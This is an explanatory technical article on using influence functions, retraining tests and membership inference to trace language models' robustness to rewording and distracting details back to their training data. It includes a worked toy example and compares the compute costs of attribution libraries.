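# Tracing robust behaviour in language models to training data with influence functions and membership inference

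## What robust behaviour is, and what it would mean for training data to explain it

Training data attribution scores each of a model's training examples by how much it contributes to something the model does. Some language models keep giving the right answer when a question is reworded or a misleading detail is added, and attribution might show whether that robustness comes from particular training examples. Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if an example counted for more or less in training. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether an example was in the training data.

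A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them. Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with the responses the developers want. Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count about 3.1 billion documents in the pretraining data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 1.7 million in its post-training data, which include the fine-tuning examples.

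The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, so each example changes the parameters, and attribution tries to work out what effect a given example's changes had.

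### A clinical question with an irrelevant sentence

One example in *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a case history in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The answer options include two blood-smear findings, smudge cells and teardrop cells, and the right answer is smudge cells. Adding a remark by the patient's aunt about her parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers changes nothing about the patient, so the answer should stay the same. However, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switches to teardrop cells. When the model writes out its reasoning, it identifies the parrot as a red herring but then uses it as a clue anyway.

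Larger models have made the same kind of mistake. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the case of a drowsy man with slurred speech, plus a sentence about his aunt's friend, who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly answered hypoglycaemia and cited the candy as evidence.

Behaviour is robust if it stays correct when the input is reworded, perturbed, drawn from another source or made misleading. A robustness measure is a single number, computed from the model, that expresses how robust the model's behaviour is. These four changes to the input are rather different, and each needs its own measure.

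### Four cases and their measures

In the simplest case, a model should give the same answer when a doctor rewords a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote several paraphrases of each question, filtered out those whose meaning had drifted, and ran 13 models on the rest without random sampling. Their measures include the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

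In the second case the data come from somewhere new. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) notes that performance figures from one hospital's data stop being a reliable guide at another hospital, or at the same one some years later. Robustness can be measured by the drop in score between the familiar source and the new one, but the size of the drop depends on which score is used. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tests a model that writes clinical reports from recordings of brain activity. At one hospital site, a version trained on another site's data scored 0.36 on word overlap with the real reports, against 0.56 for a version trained on the site's own data. On similarity in meaning the gap was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.87. The two sites write their reports in different styles, and word overlap penalises differences in style, so tracing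 the larger drop back to training data might explain the difference in writing style rather than in medical content.

The third case is resistance to a spurious cue, an input feature that goes with the right answer in training but does not determine it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) divides the test questions into groups, one for each combination of correct answer and cue, and measures the average loss in the worst group minus the average loss over all questions. A model that relies on the cue does well in the groups where cue and answer agree, which keeps its overall average loss low, but it fails in the groups where they disagree.

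The parrot fits this definition only loosely, since training data is unlikely to pair feathers with blood cells. A more plausible cue is the presence of a medical term, which usually points towards the answer because nearly every sentence in an exam question matters. Models may learn to rely on this cue from exam-style training data, a conjecture that attribution ought to be able to check. The errors are consistent with it. Hong and colleagues wrote each distracting sentence to favour one particular wrong option, and models chose that option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without the sentence.

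In the fourth case, the right response is to give no answer. The clinical model should abstain if the history leaves out a test result needed for the diagnosis, and a model asked for a lethal dose should refuse, even when the request is disguised as research for a novel. Such a disguise is adversarial wording, meaning rewording by someone who wants the model to fail. The natural measure here is the refusal rate over the disguised versions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that abstained from everything would score a perfect 1, so a second measure is needed for answerable questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) finds that the same models that reliably refuse questions with essential information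 missing still compute an answer when a question rests on an impossible premise.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is an average over questions, so models that behave very differently can have the same accuracy. For example, two models might each be right 60% of the time over many wordings of many questions, but one gets the same 60% of questions right in every wording, while the other gets every question right in 60% of its wordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting the variance of correctness into a part between questions, which reflects difficulty, and a part within each question, which reflects wording. Its brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For real models, *Brittlebench* reports that harmless changes to the input could account for up to half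 of the variance.

Faghih and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The small model Qwen3-1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote over all wordings. Its grade differed between the two on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

A more accurate model can also be less robust to distraction. In Hong and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original medical questions, 63.4% to 61.7%. When a distracting sentence was added, Qwen fell to 33.7% and Llama to 40.7%. All nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points. However, these figures come from a stress test in which the researchers kept, for each question, the sentence that most misled a separate model. Training that raises accuracy can harm another kind of robustness. *AbstentionBench*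 (2025) reports that fine-tuning models for reasoning improved their answers but made them worse at abstaining.

Accuracy still matters. A model that guesses at random would show no drop in accuracy when the parrot appears, which would look like perfect robustness.

For attribution there is a further requirement. Influence functions work with gradients, so the measure has to change smoothly as the parameters change, and a count of right answers does not: it stays flat until an answer flips. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth quantity. Luo and colleagues report abstention recall as their result, but compute influence on the average log-probability that the model assigns to suitable abstaining responses, over 300 separate queries. For the clinical example a natural choice is the loss on the altered questions minus the loss on the originals:

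$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\ell(q_j^{+};\theta)-\ell(q_j;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q_j$ is one of $M$ questions with its correct answer, $q_j^{+}$ is the same question with the irrelevant sentence added, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the right answer has probability 0.8 without the aunt's remark and 0.3 with it, the difference in loss for that question is about 0.98. A smaller difference generally means more robustness, but the difference also shrinks if the model gets worse at the original questions. A training example can therefore appear to improve robustness just by making the model worse at those questions, so it is safer to look at the two losses separately as well.

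### Presence, resemblance and cause

Some evidence suggests that training data affect how well a model resists distraction. Vishwanath and colleagues compared two medical models, Meerkat and UltraMedical, which other groups had fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Meerkat resisted distraction significantly better than the original, while UltraMedical did slightly but not significantly worse. But Meerkat's advantage seems to disappear on the harder distractors of Hong and colleagues, where it loses about 25 points and Llama-3-8B-Instruct loses about 24. Even a reliable difference between two such models would not show which of the many fine-tuning examples had produced it.

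Suppose the fine-tuning data contain a case history with a pointless remark about a neighbour's illness, followed by the correct diagnosis. It is tempting to call this example the source of the model's robustness, but that runs together three separate questions:

- Was the example in the training data?
- Does it resemble the behaviour?
- Would the behaviour change if the model had trained without it?

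Only the last is causal. A document must be in the training data to have an effect, but most of the data may make no noticeable difference to a given behaviour. Membership inference addresses presence when the training data are secret, but public data can be searched directly. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, searches all 3.2 billion training documents of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct for word-for-word matches with the model's output and returns them in about 4.5 seconds. In one demonstration, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the search found a line of its calculation verbatim in the post-training data. This match establishes presence and resemblance, but it does not show whether the model would have failed without that document. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes.

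In practice, the training passages that most resemble a model's answer can differ from those that cause it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the training text behind factual answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, a standard search method that ranks text by shared words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influence the model. They measured influence by training for one more step on each retrieved passage and recording the change in the answer's probability. Many of the influential passages never stated the fact, but reinforced the model's expectations about common names or kinds of relation. The two rankings became more similar as models grew. The gap could well be wider for robustness, because a passage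 can state a fact directly, but it is much less clear what a passage that teaches a model to ignore parrots would look like.

### The leave-one-out effect

The causal question has an exact form. Train the model on all the data and call the resulting parameters $\hat\theta$. Train it again in the same way without one example $z$, and call the result $\hat\theta_{-z}$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a behaviour $f$ is

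$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)$$

If $f$ is the difference in losses above, a positive effect means that retraining without the example makes the model easier to distract, so the example was supporting robustness. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats influence functions as a first-order approximation to this effect. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), designers of newer methods mostly justify them by their agreement with such retraining.

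Nobody can measure the effect of removing each example from a large model's training data, because that takes one complete training run per example. The corpus that Chang and colleagues used, a modest one by current standards, has 365 million examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that an example's influence can also depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the data, so comparing two runs may show mostly noise. They also note that related examples tend to have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If a thousand case histories each contain a harmless aside, deleting one may do nothing measurable, even though deleting all thousand would ruin the behaviour. That seems the likelier situation for something as general as ignoring irrelevant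 detail.

The calculation is feasible for a handful of examples. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, removed each of 50 randomly chosen sequences in turn and replayed training without it, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It held the rest of the training run fixed and used high numerical precision, because the changes in loss were so small. The results can be used to check estimates that take less compute, but they don't rank a whole training set.

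### What access each method needs

The methods differ in what an investigator must have in hand.

| Method | Model weights | Training data | Ability to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Not needed | All of it | Not needed |
| Membership inference | Often the model's output probabilities are enough | Only the example under test | Needed for tests that compare against other trained models |
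| Influence functions | Needed, to compute gradients | Every example to be scored, plus a sample to estimate curvature | Not needed |
| Leave-one-out and other retraining tests | The starting point of the training run | All of it, with the training recipe | Needed |

Influence functions avoid retraining but still require a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a more compact way to store gradients, reports about 70 hours of preparation for a 7-billion-parameter model with 2.2 million examples, and 186 to 200 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million examples.

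Outsiders cannot meet these requirements for the most robust models. In the tests by Vishwanath and colleagues, remarks that used medical words in a non-medical sense lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points for proprietary models and 10.9 for general open models. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern with chest X-rays. Adding up to five irrelevant earlier reports barely changed the scores of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while general-purpose open models were affected most. Romanou and colleagues found that typing errors and similar word-level changes could still lower GPT-5's score by about 9 points when it ran with minimal reasoning. Anyone with a paid account can measure such drops, but tracing them requires weights and training data, which the companies keep private. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore decline to say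 why the proprietary models were more robust.

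## Theory: how an influence function scores an example's effect on robustness

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model by calculating how the parameters would change if one example's weight changed slightly. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in 1974 to study how strongly a single observation can affect an estimate. Statisticians mostly applied it to small problems, such as one with 24 data points and 10 parameters, until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

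### From a change in weight to a score

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original model. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the example. With $\varepsilon=1/n$ the extra term adds a second copy.

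The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon})+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_{\varepsilon})=0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and its rate of change is the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term contributes the example's own gradient. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

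$$\frac{d\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The chain rule then converts a movement of the parameters into a change in any differentiable measure $f$, including a robustness measure:

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence score. Since deletion corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\tfrac1n\,\mathcal I_f(z)$.

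The gradient of $f$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the measure fastest, and training on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the example's gradient. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Where the training loss curves steeply, $z$ can shift the parameters only slightly, because even a small move would worsen the fit to other examples, but it can shift them much further in flat directions. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful.

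The sign of a score is often confusing because its meaning varies between papers. Here, a positive score means that more weight on the example raises $f$, so when $f$ is a loss, a positive score marks a harmful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) keeps the formula above but takes $f$ to be the log-probability of a response, so a positive score marks an example that makes the response more likely. When $f$ is the loss on altered questions minus the loss on the originals, a positive score marks an example that makes the model easier to distract.

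The same reasoning covers edits to a training example. Koh and Liang replace $z$ with a changed version $z'$ by gradually moving weight from one to the other, and the predicted effect is $\tfrac1n\left[\mathcal I_f(z')-\mathcal I_f(z)\right]$. The edit need not be small, which suits text. In principle, this formula could predict how a model's robustness would change if a developer inserted a pointless remark into a training case history.

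The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model trained to the minimum of that loss. Language models meet neither condition. Unfinished training and random seeds both make the estimate differ from the result of retraining.

### Choosing a measure with a usable gradient

Accuracy and refusal rate are based on counts, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere and the formula would give every training example a score of zero. Each therefore needs a smooth substitute that follows it closely.

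Koh and Liang tested such a substitution on a classifier whose training loss has a kink. Influence scores computed from the kinked loss greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Scores computed from a smoothed version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original loss, and the correlation was still 0.91 when the smoothing was a hundred times coarser. The kink was in the training loss, not in the measure, but the result suggests that the exact form of a substitute may not matter much if it closely approximates what it replaces.

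For questions with a right answer, the usual stand-in is the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are an alternative. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives a simple relation between the two:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. A model that resists a distraction is confident in the right answer with and without the distraction, so that question contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the difference in losses. The questions that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, dominate that gradient. Scores based on the loss therefore tend to explain a model's failures of robustness better than its successes, and log-odds look like the better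 choice for explaining successes.

An investigator can choose $f$, but the derivation requires $\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$ to be the gradient of the loss that the developers minimised. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* replaces the loss with log-odds for the training documents as well. That may help to find relevant documents, but the result no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

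Refusals are harder to measure because a model can refuse in many ways, so there is no single correct response whose probability could serve as the measure. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, describes a method for behaviours that need a judge. The investigator samples several responses to a prompt, and a second language model grades each one by how strongly it shows the behaviour. The library then treats the grades as rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and takes the gradient of its loss. Reducing this loss makes responses with above-average grades more likely relative to the others. The method works because the average grade over random samples changes smoothly with the parameters, even though each response either is a refusal or is not. However, if all the sampled responses are refusals, they all get the average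 grade and the gradient vanishes, so the method cannot explain a refusal that the model gives every time.

### What a contrast adds

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the score for the difference in losses splits into two:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{altered}-\text{original}}(z)=\mathcal I_{\text{altered}}(z)-\mathcal I_{\text{original}}(z)$$

A training example that changes the loss equally on both versions of a question has no effect on the difference between the two losses. A textbook chapter on blood cells, for example, may lower the loss on every haematology question, with or without a remark about parrots. It would rank near the top for either version alone, but its score for the difference would be near zero.

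How much this matters in practice depends on the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models and traced four grammatical patterns to their training sentences. They ranked the training sentences by influence on a correct test sentence, and again by the difference between that influence and the influence on a nearly identical incorrect sentence. The two rankings were similar for sentences such as "There are few cars", but using the difference was essential for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") and for words like "anymore" that need a negation. Distracted and undistracted versions of a case history also share nearly all their words, so I expect using the difference to be essential there too.

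Sindlinger and colleagues divide each gradient by its own length before comparing it with others, so that a few very large gradients don't dominate. Because the two test sentences have gradients of different lengths, subtracting one normalised score from the other does not give the influence on the difference in losses. Estimating that influence, which is needed to predict the effect of a removal, requires subtracting before any normalisation.

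### A calculation with three examples

A model with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. It predicts a diagnosis, 1 for present and 0 for absent, from two inputs: a real clinical sign and a spurious cue. Its output is $\theta_1\times\text{sign}+\theta_2\times\text{cue}$. There are three training examples:

- A has both the sign and the cue, and the diagnosis is present: input (1, 1), target 1.
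- B has the sign without the cue, and the diagnosis is present: input (1, 0), target 1.
- C has the cue without the sign, and the diagnosis is absent: input (0, 1), target 0.

The training loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, plus half the squared length of the parameter vector, a ridge penalty that keeps the parameters small. Because the loss is a sum rather than an average, deleting an example changes its weight by −1 instead of $-1/n$.

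The robustness measure is $f=\theta_2$, the model's dependence on the cue. It is already a contrast because it equals the output for (1, 1) minus the output for (1, 0). A perfectly robust model would have $\theta_2=0$.

The Hessian adds up the contributions of the three inputs and the penalty:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

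The fitted parameters are (0.625, 0.125), so cue dependence is 0.125. Each example's gradient is its prediction error times its input. The model predicts 0.75 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.125 for C, so their gradients are (−0.25, −0.25), (−0.375, 0) and (0, 0.125).

The gradient of $f$ is (0, 1), and multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives (−0.125, 0.375). The predicted change in cue dependence when an example is absent is the product of this vector with the example's gradient:

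- A: (−0.125)(−0.25) + (0.375)(−0.25) = −0.0625
- B: (−0.125)(−0.375) + (0.375)(0) = +0.047
- C: (−0.125)(0) + (0.375)(0.125) = +0.047

The signs make sense because A is the only example that pairs the cue with the diagnosis, so removing it would make the model depend less on the cue. C shows the cue without the disease, so removing it would make the model depend on the cue more.

B supports robustness even though it does not contain the cue. It shows that the sign is enough for the diagnosis, and without it the model would attribute more of A's outcome to the cue. This indirect effect comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, so a method that ignored them would give B a score of zero. If the same holds in language models, some of the training data that makes a model resistant to distraction may not contain any distractions.

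If the score used only the output on (1, 1) instead of the contrast, the predicted changes would be −0.125 for A, −0.094 for B and +0.031 for C. A and B would then seem to have similar effects, since both raise the output when the sign is present. Only the contrast shows that they have opposite effects on robustness.

### Leverage, and why the estimates are too small

Solving the problem again without each example gives the exact answers. The rescaled estimates in the table apply a correction for leverage.

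| Removed | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0625 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| B | +0.047 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| C | +0.047 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| B and C | +0.094 | +0.150 | +0.208 |

The plain estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small. They use the curvature of the loss with all three examples present, but deleting an example also removes the curvature it contributed, so the parameters move further.

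An example's leverage measures how much of the curvature in its own direction comes from that example. For squared loss, the leverage is $h=x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the example's input. It is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B and C. Dividing each estimate by $1-h$ gives the exact answer, which doubles the estimate for A and multiplies the estimates for B and C by 1.6.

This correction is the rescaled influence function from *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). In general, it replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian of the loss without the example, which is equivalent to taking one step of Newton's method towards the new minimum. For squared loss that step lands exactly on the minimum, so the match in the table is perfect, but for other losses it is an approximation. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the correction needs no second matrix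 inversion, because the leverage is $\hat y(1-\hat y)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction by fitting logistic regressions to features of images, sounds and emails and removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The plain estimates were typically too small, and the rescaled ones were close to the results of refitting in nearly every case. The plain and rescaled estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or when the ridge penalty was strong. In large language models, parameters far outnumber examples. The 7-billion-parameter model in *LoRIF* had 2.2 million training examples, or more than 3,000 parameters per example, so plain scores may well understate the effects of removal there. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test the correction on language models, though, and outside simple models it takes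 little compute only if each example contributes to the Hessian in a few directions.

Leverage varies between examples and tends to be higher for unusual ones, so the scores are too small by different factors and their ranking can be wrong. For example, the plain score could rank a rare case history with a misleading remark too low.

Rescaling does not solve the problem of redundant examples. The true effect of removing B and C together is 0.208, more than twice the sum of the plain estimates, and the rescaled estimates add up to only 0.150. Each estimate is for removing one example while the other stays. If only B is removed, C still counters the cue, and if only C is removed, B still shows that the sign is enough. Removing both leaves only A, which does not distinguish the sign from the cue, so the model gives them equal weights of one third.

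Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between their summed estimates and a Newton step that removes the whole group at once. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed, and it is tight only if different examples affect nearly unrelated directions. Case histories that all train a model to ignore a harmless aside would probably violate that condition, so a sum of scores is safer for ranking groups of examples than for predicting the effect of deleting one of those groups.

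### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of the toy model has four entries. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would take up about 200 billion gigabytes, which is too large to store, let alone invert.

Koh and Liang first compute the product of the inverse Hessian and $\nabla f$, which is a single vector, and then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. This order requires the difficult step, the inverse-Hessian product, only once per measure instead of once per training example. Approximate methods differ mainly in how they compute this product.

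Most of them also replace the Hessian with another matrix, because a model that has not reached a minimum can have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian meaningless. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ approximates the Hessian by treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, and its curvature is never negative. Adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal (damping) makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, the ranking is the same as with no Hessian at all.

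**Gradient similarity** replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score depends only on how well the gradient of $f$ lines up with the example's gradient. It needs the least compute of the methods because it doesn't require a preliminary pass over the data to estimate curvature. In the toy calculation, it ranks A and C correctly but misses B.

**LiSSA** builds up the inverse step by step. It starts from the vector $v=\nabla f$ and repeats the update

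$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},\qquad r_0=v$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small random batch of training data and $\alpha$ is a step size small enough for the process to converge. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. The method never forms the matrix, because software can compute the product of a curvature matrix and a vector directly, for about the price of a gradient.

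In the toy problem, with $\alpha=0.25$, the exact Hessian and no damping, LiSSA starts from gradient similarity, which gives B an effect of zero. The next three steps raise the estimate to 0.023, 0.035 and 0.041, roughly halving the error each time as it converges to 0.047. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that the error shrinks geometrically in general, but the rate depends on the flattest direction of the loss and can be very slow. Large networks often need thousands of steps, which must be repeated for every new measure.

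**Random projection** instead multiplies each gradient by a suitable random matrix, which leaves a vector with far fewer entries. Dot products between the projected gradients stay close to those between the originals, and the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) applies one random matrix to the full gradient. It works with the log-odds, then corrects the result back towards the ordinary loss.

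TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts, projects each weight matrix's gradient from both sides with two small random matrices, because a single large one would take up too much memory. It estimates curvature from the average products of the projected gradients, then scales every gradient to the same length. The curvature estimate mixes training examples with test queries to reduce the influence of the directions that the queries share most. This is useful when all the queries share a format, such as exam questions. But if every query also contains an irrelevant sentence, the adjustment might suppress the signal needed to study robustness.

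Scaling to equal length also has side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues found that very short texts, such as a place name and a date, rose in the rankings for factual questions. They attribute this to the scaling, which magnifies a single mention in a short text.

### EK-FAC in detail

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) fits a compact approximation of $G$ once and reuses it for every measure. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing the inverse product.

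For language models, $G$ equals the average outer product of gradients with themselves. The method computes these gradients on next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. TrackStar instead uses the actual next tokens, as in ordinary training, which is simpler but follows the true curvature less closely.

EK-FAC then ignores curvature between different weight matrices, which splits one enormous curvature matrix into a separate block for each weight matrix. This loses some indirect effects. If the sign and the cue in the toy model belonged to different layers, this step would remove the off-diagonal entries and B would again score zero.

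The blocks are still too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries. But the gradient of a weight matrix has a special structure: at each token it is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ with respect to the layer's output. If $a$ and $g$ were statistically independent, the block would split into two small matrices:

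$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}],\quad S=\mathbb E[gg^{\top}]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. In the example layer, $A$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million entries. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so we only need to invert these two small matrices. Up to this point, the method is the same as the older K-FAC.

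The eigenvalue correction repairs part of the damage from assuming independence. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be a product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one, as the average squared size of the sampled gradients in that direction. Computing the product with the inverse then takes three operations:

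1. Rotate the gradient of $f$ into these directions.
2. Divide each entry by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$.
3. Rotate the result back.

In a language model, a layer's gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, and neighbouring tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues compute $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but measure the curvatures from the complete sums, so the correction captures some of the dependence between tokens.

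It is unclear how much the correction improves the rankings. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97, and EK-FAC was only marginally better at finding the relevant sentences. They decided the extra pass over the data was not worth it. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on how accurate the measured curvatures are, but they assume its directions are exactly right, which the approximations above do not guarantee.

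EK-FAC scores also break down into a sum over layers and over the tokens of the training text. This could show, for instance, whether the influence of a training case history comes from the diagnosis or from the pointless remark. Grosse and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the contribution at one token, because it also depends on the text before and after it. They learned little from whether a particular token's contribution was positive or negative.

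### Memory and computing time

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one curvature value per weight. Relative to the layer's own weights, this takes

$$\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1$$

times as much memory. The factor is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer that is four times as wide on one side as on the other, a common shape in language models. Grosse and colleagues reduced the burden by leaving out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and by splitting the blocks further in their largest models.

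Projection reduces storage much more. *dattri-LLM* shortens each side of a weight matrix's gradient to 64 dimensions, leaving 4,096 numbers per matrix. Its tests on a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters cover 196 weight matrices, so each training example needs about 800,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. The full gradient would need about 15 gigabytes.

*dattri-LLM* also compares several libraries on the same hardware. These are the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and training sequences of 512 tokens. Kronfluence is another open library for K-FAC and EK-FAC.

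| Method | Library | GPU memory, one sequence at a time | Sequences per second, four H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | dattri-LLM | 8.7 GB | 186 |
| Gradient similarity | Bergson | 8.5 GB | 43 |
| EK-FAC, projected | dattri-LLM | 12.9 GB | 116 |
| EK-FAC, full size | Bergson | 90.8 GB | 1 |
| EK-FAC, full size | Kronfluence | 73.7 GB | 1 |

The speeds come from a job with only 512 sequences and include the one-off work of fitting the curvature, so a longer job would probably run faster per sequence. The difference in memory is harder to avoid. Quirke and colleagues report that a single machine with eight A100 GPUs could run Bergson's gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model, but full-size EK-FAC only on a 14-billion-parameter model. *dattri-LLM* ran EK-FAC with projection on a 110-billion-parameter model across four H200s.

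Once the curvature takes little compute, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. In one approach, they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is poorly suited to robustness, because the examples that teach a model to ignore distractions may share no distinctive words with the test questions. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then scored all the queries in one pass over the data. Bergson can also save the training gradients to disk, so an investigator can try a different robustness measure by computing only its gradient, without another pass over the training data.

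The approximations that need less compute can be less accurate. *dattri-LLM* checked several methods against its replayed training runs, each of which left out one sequence. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, and the time to score 64 queries against 512 short sequences on one B200 GPU.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OLMo-3-7B, 7 billion parameters |
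|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 in 15 seconds | 0.30 in 2 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.37 in 6 minutes |

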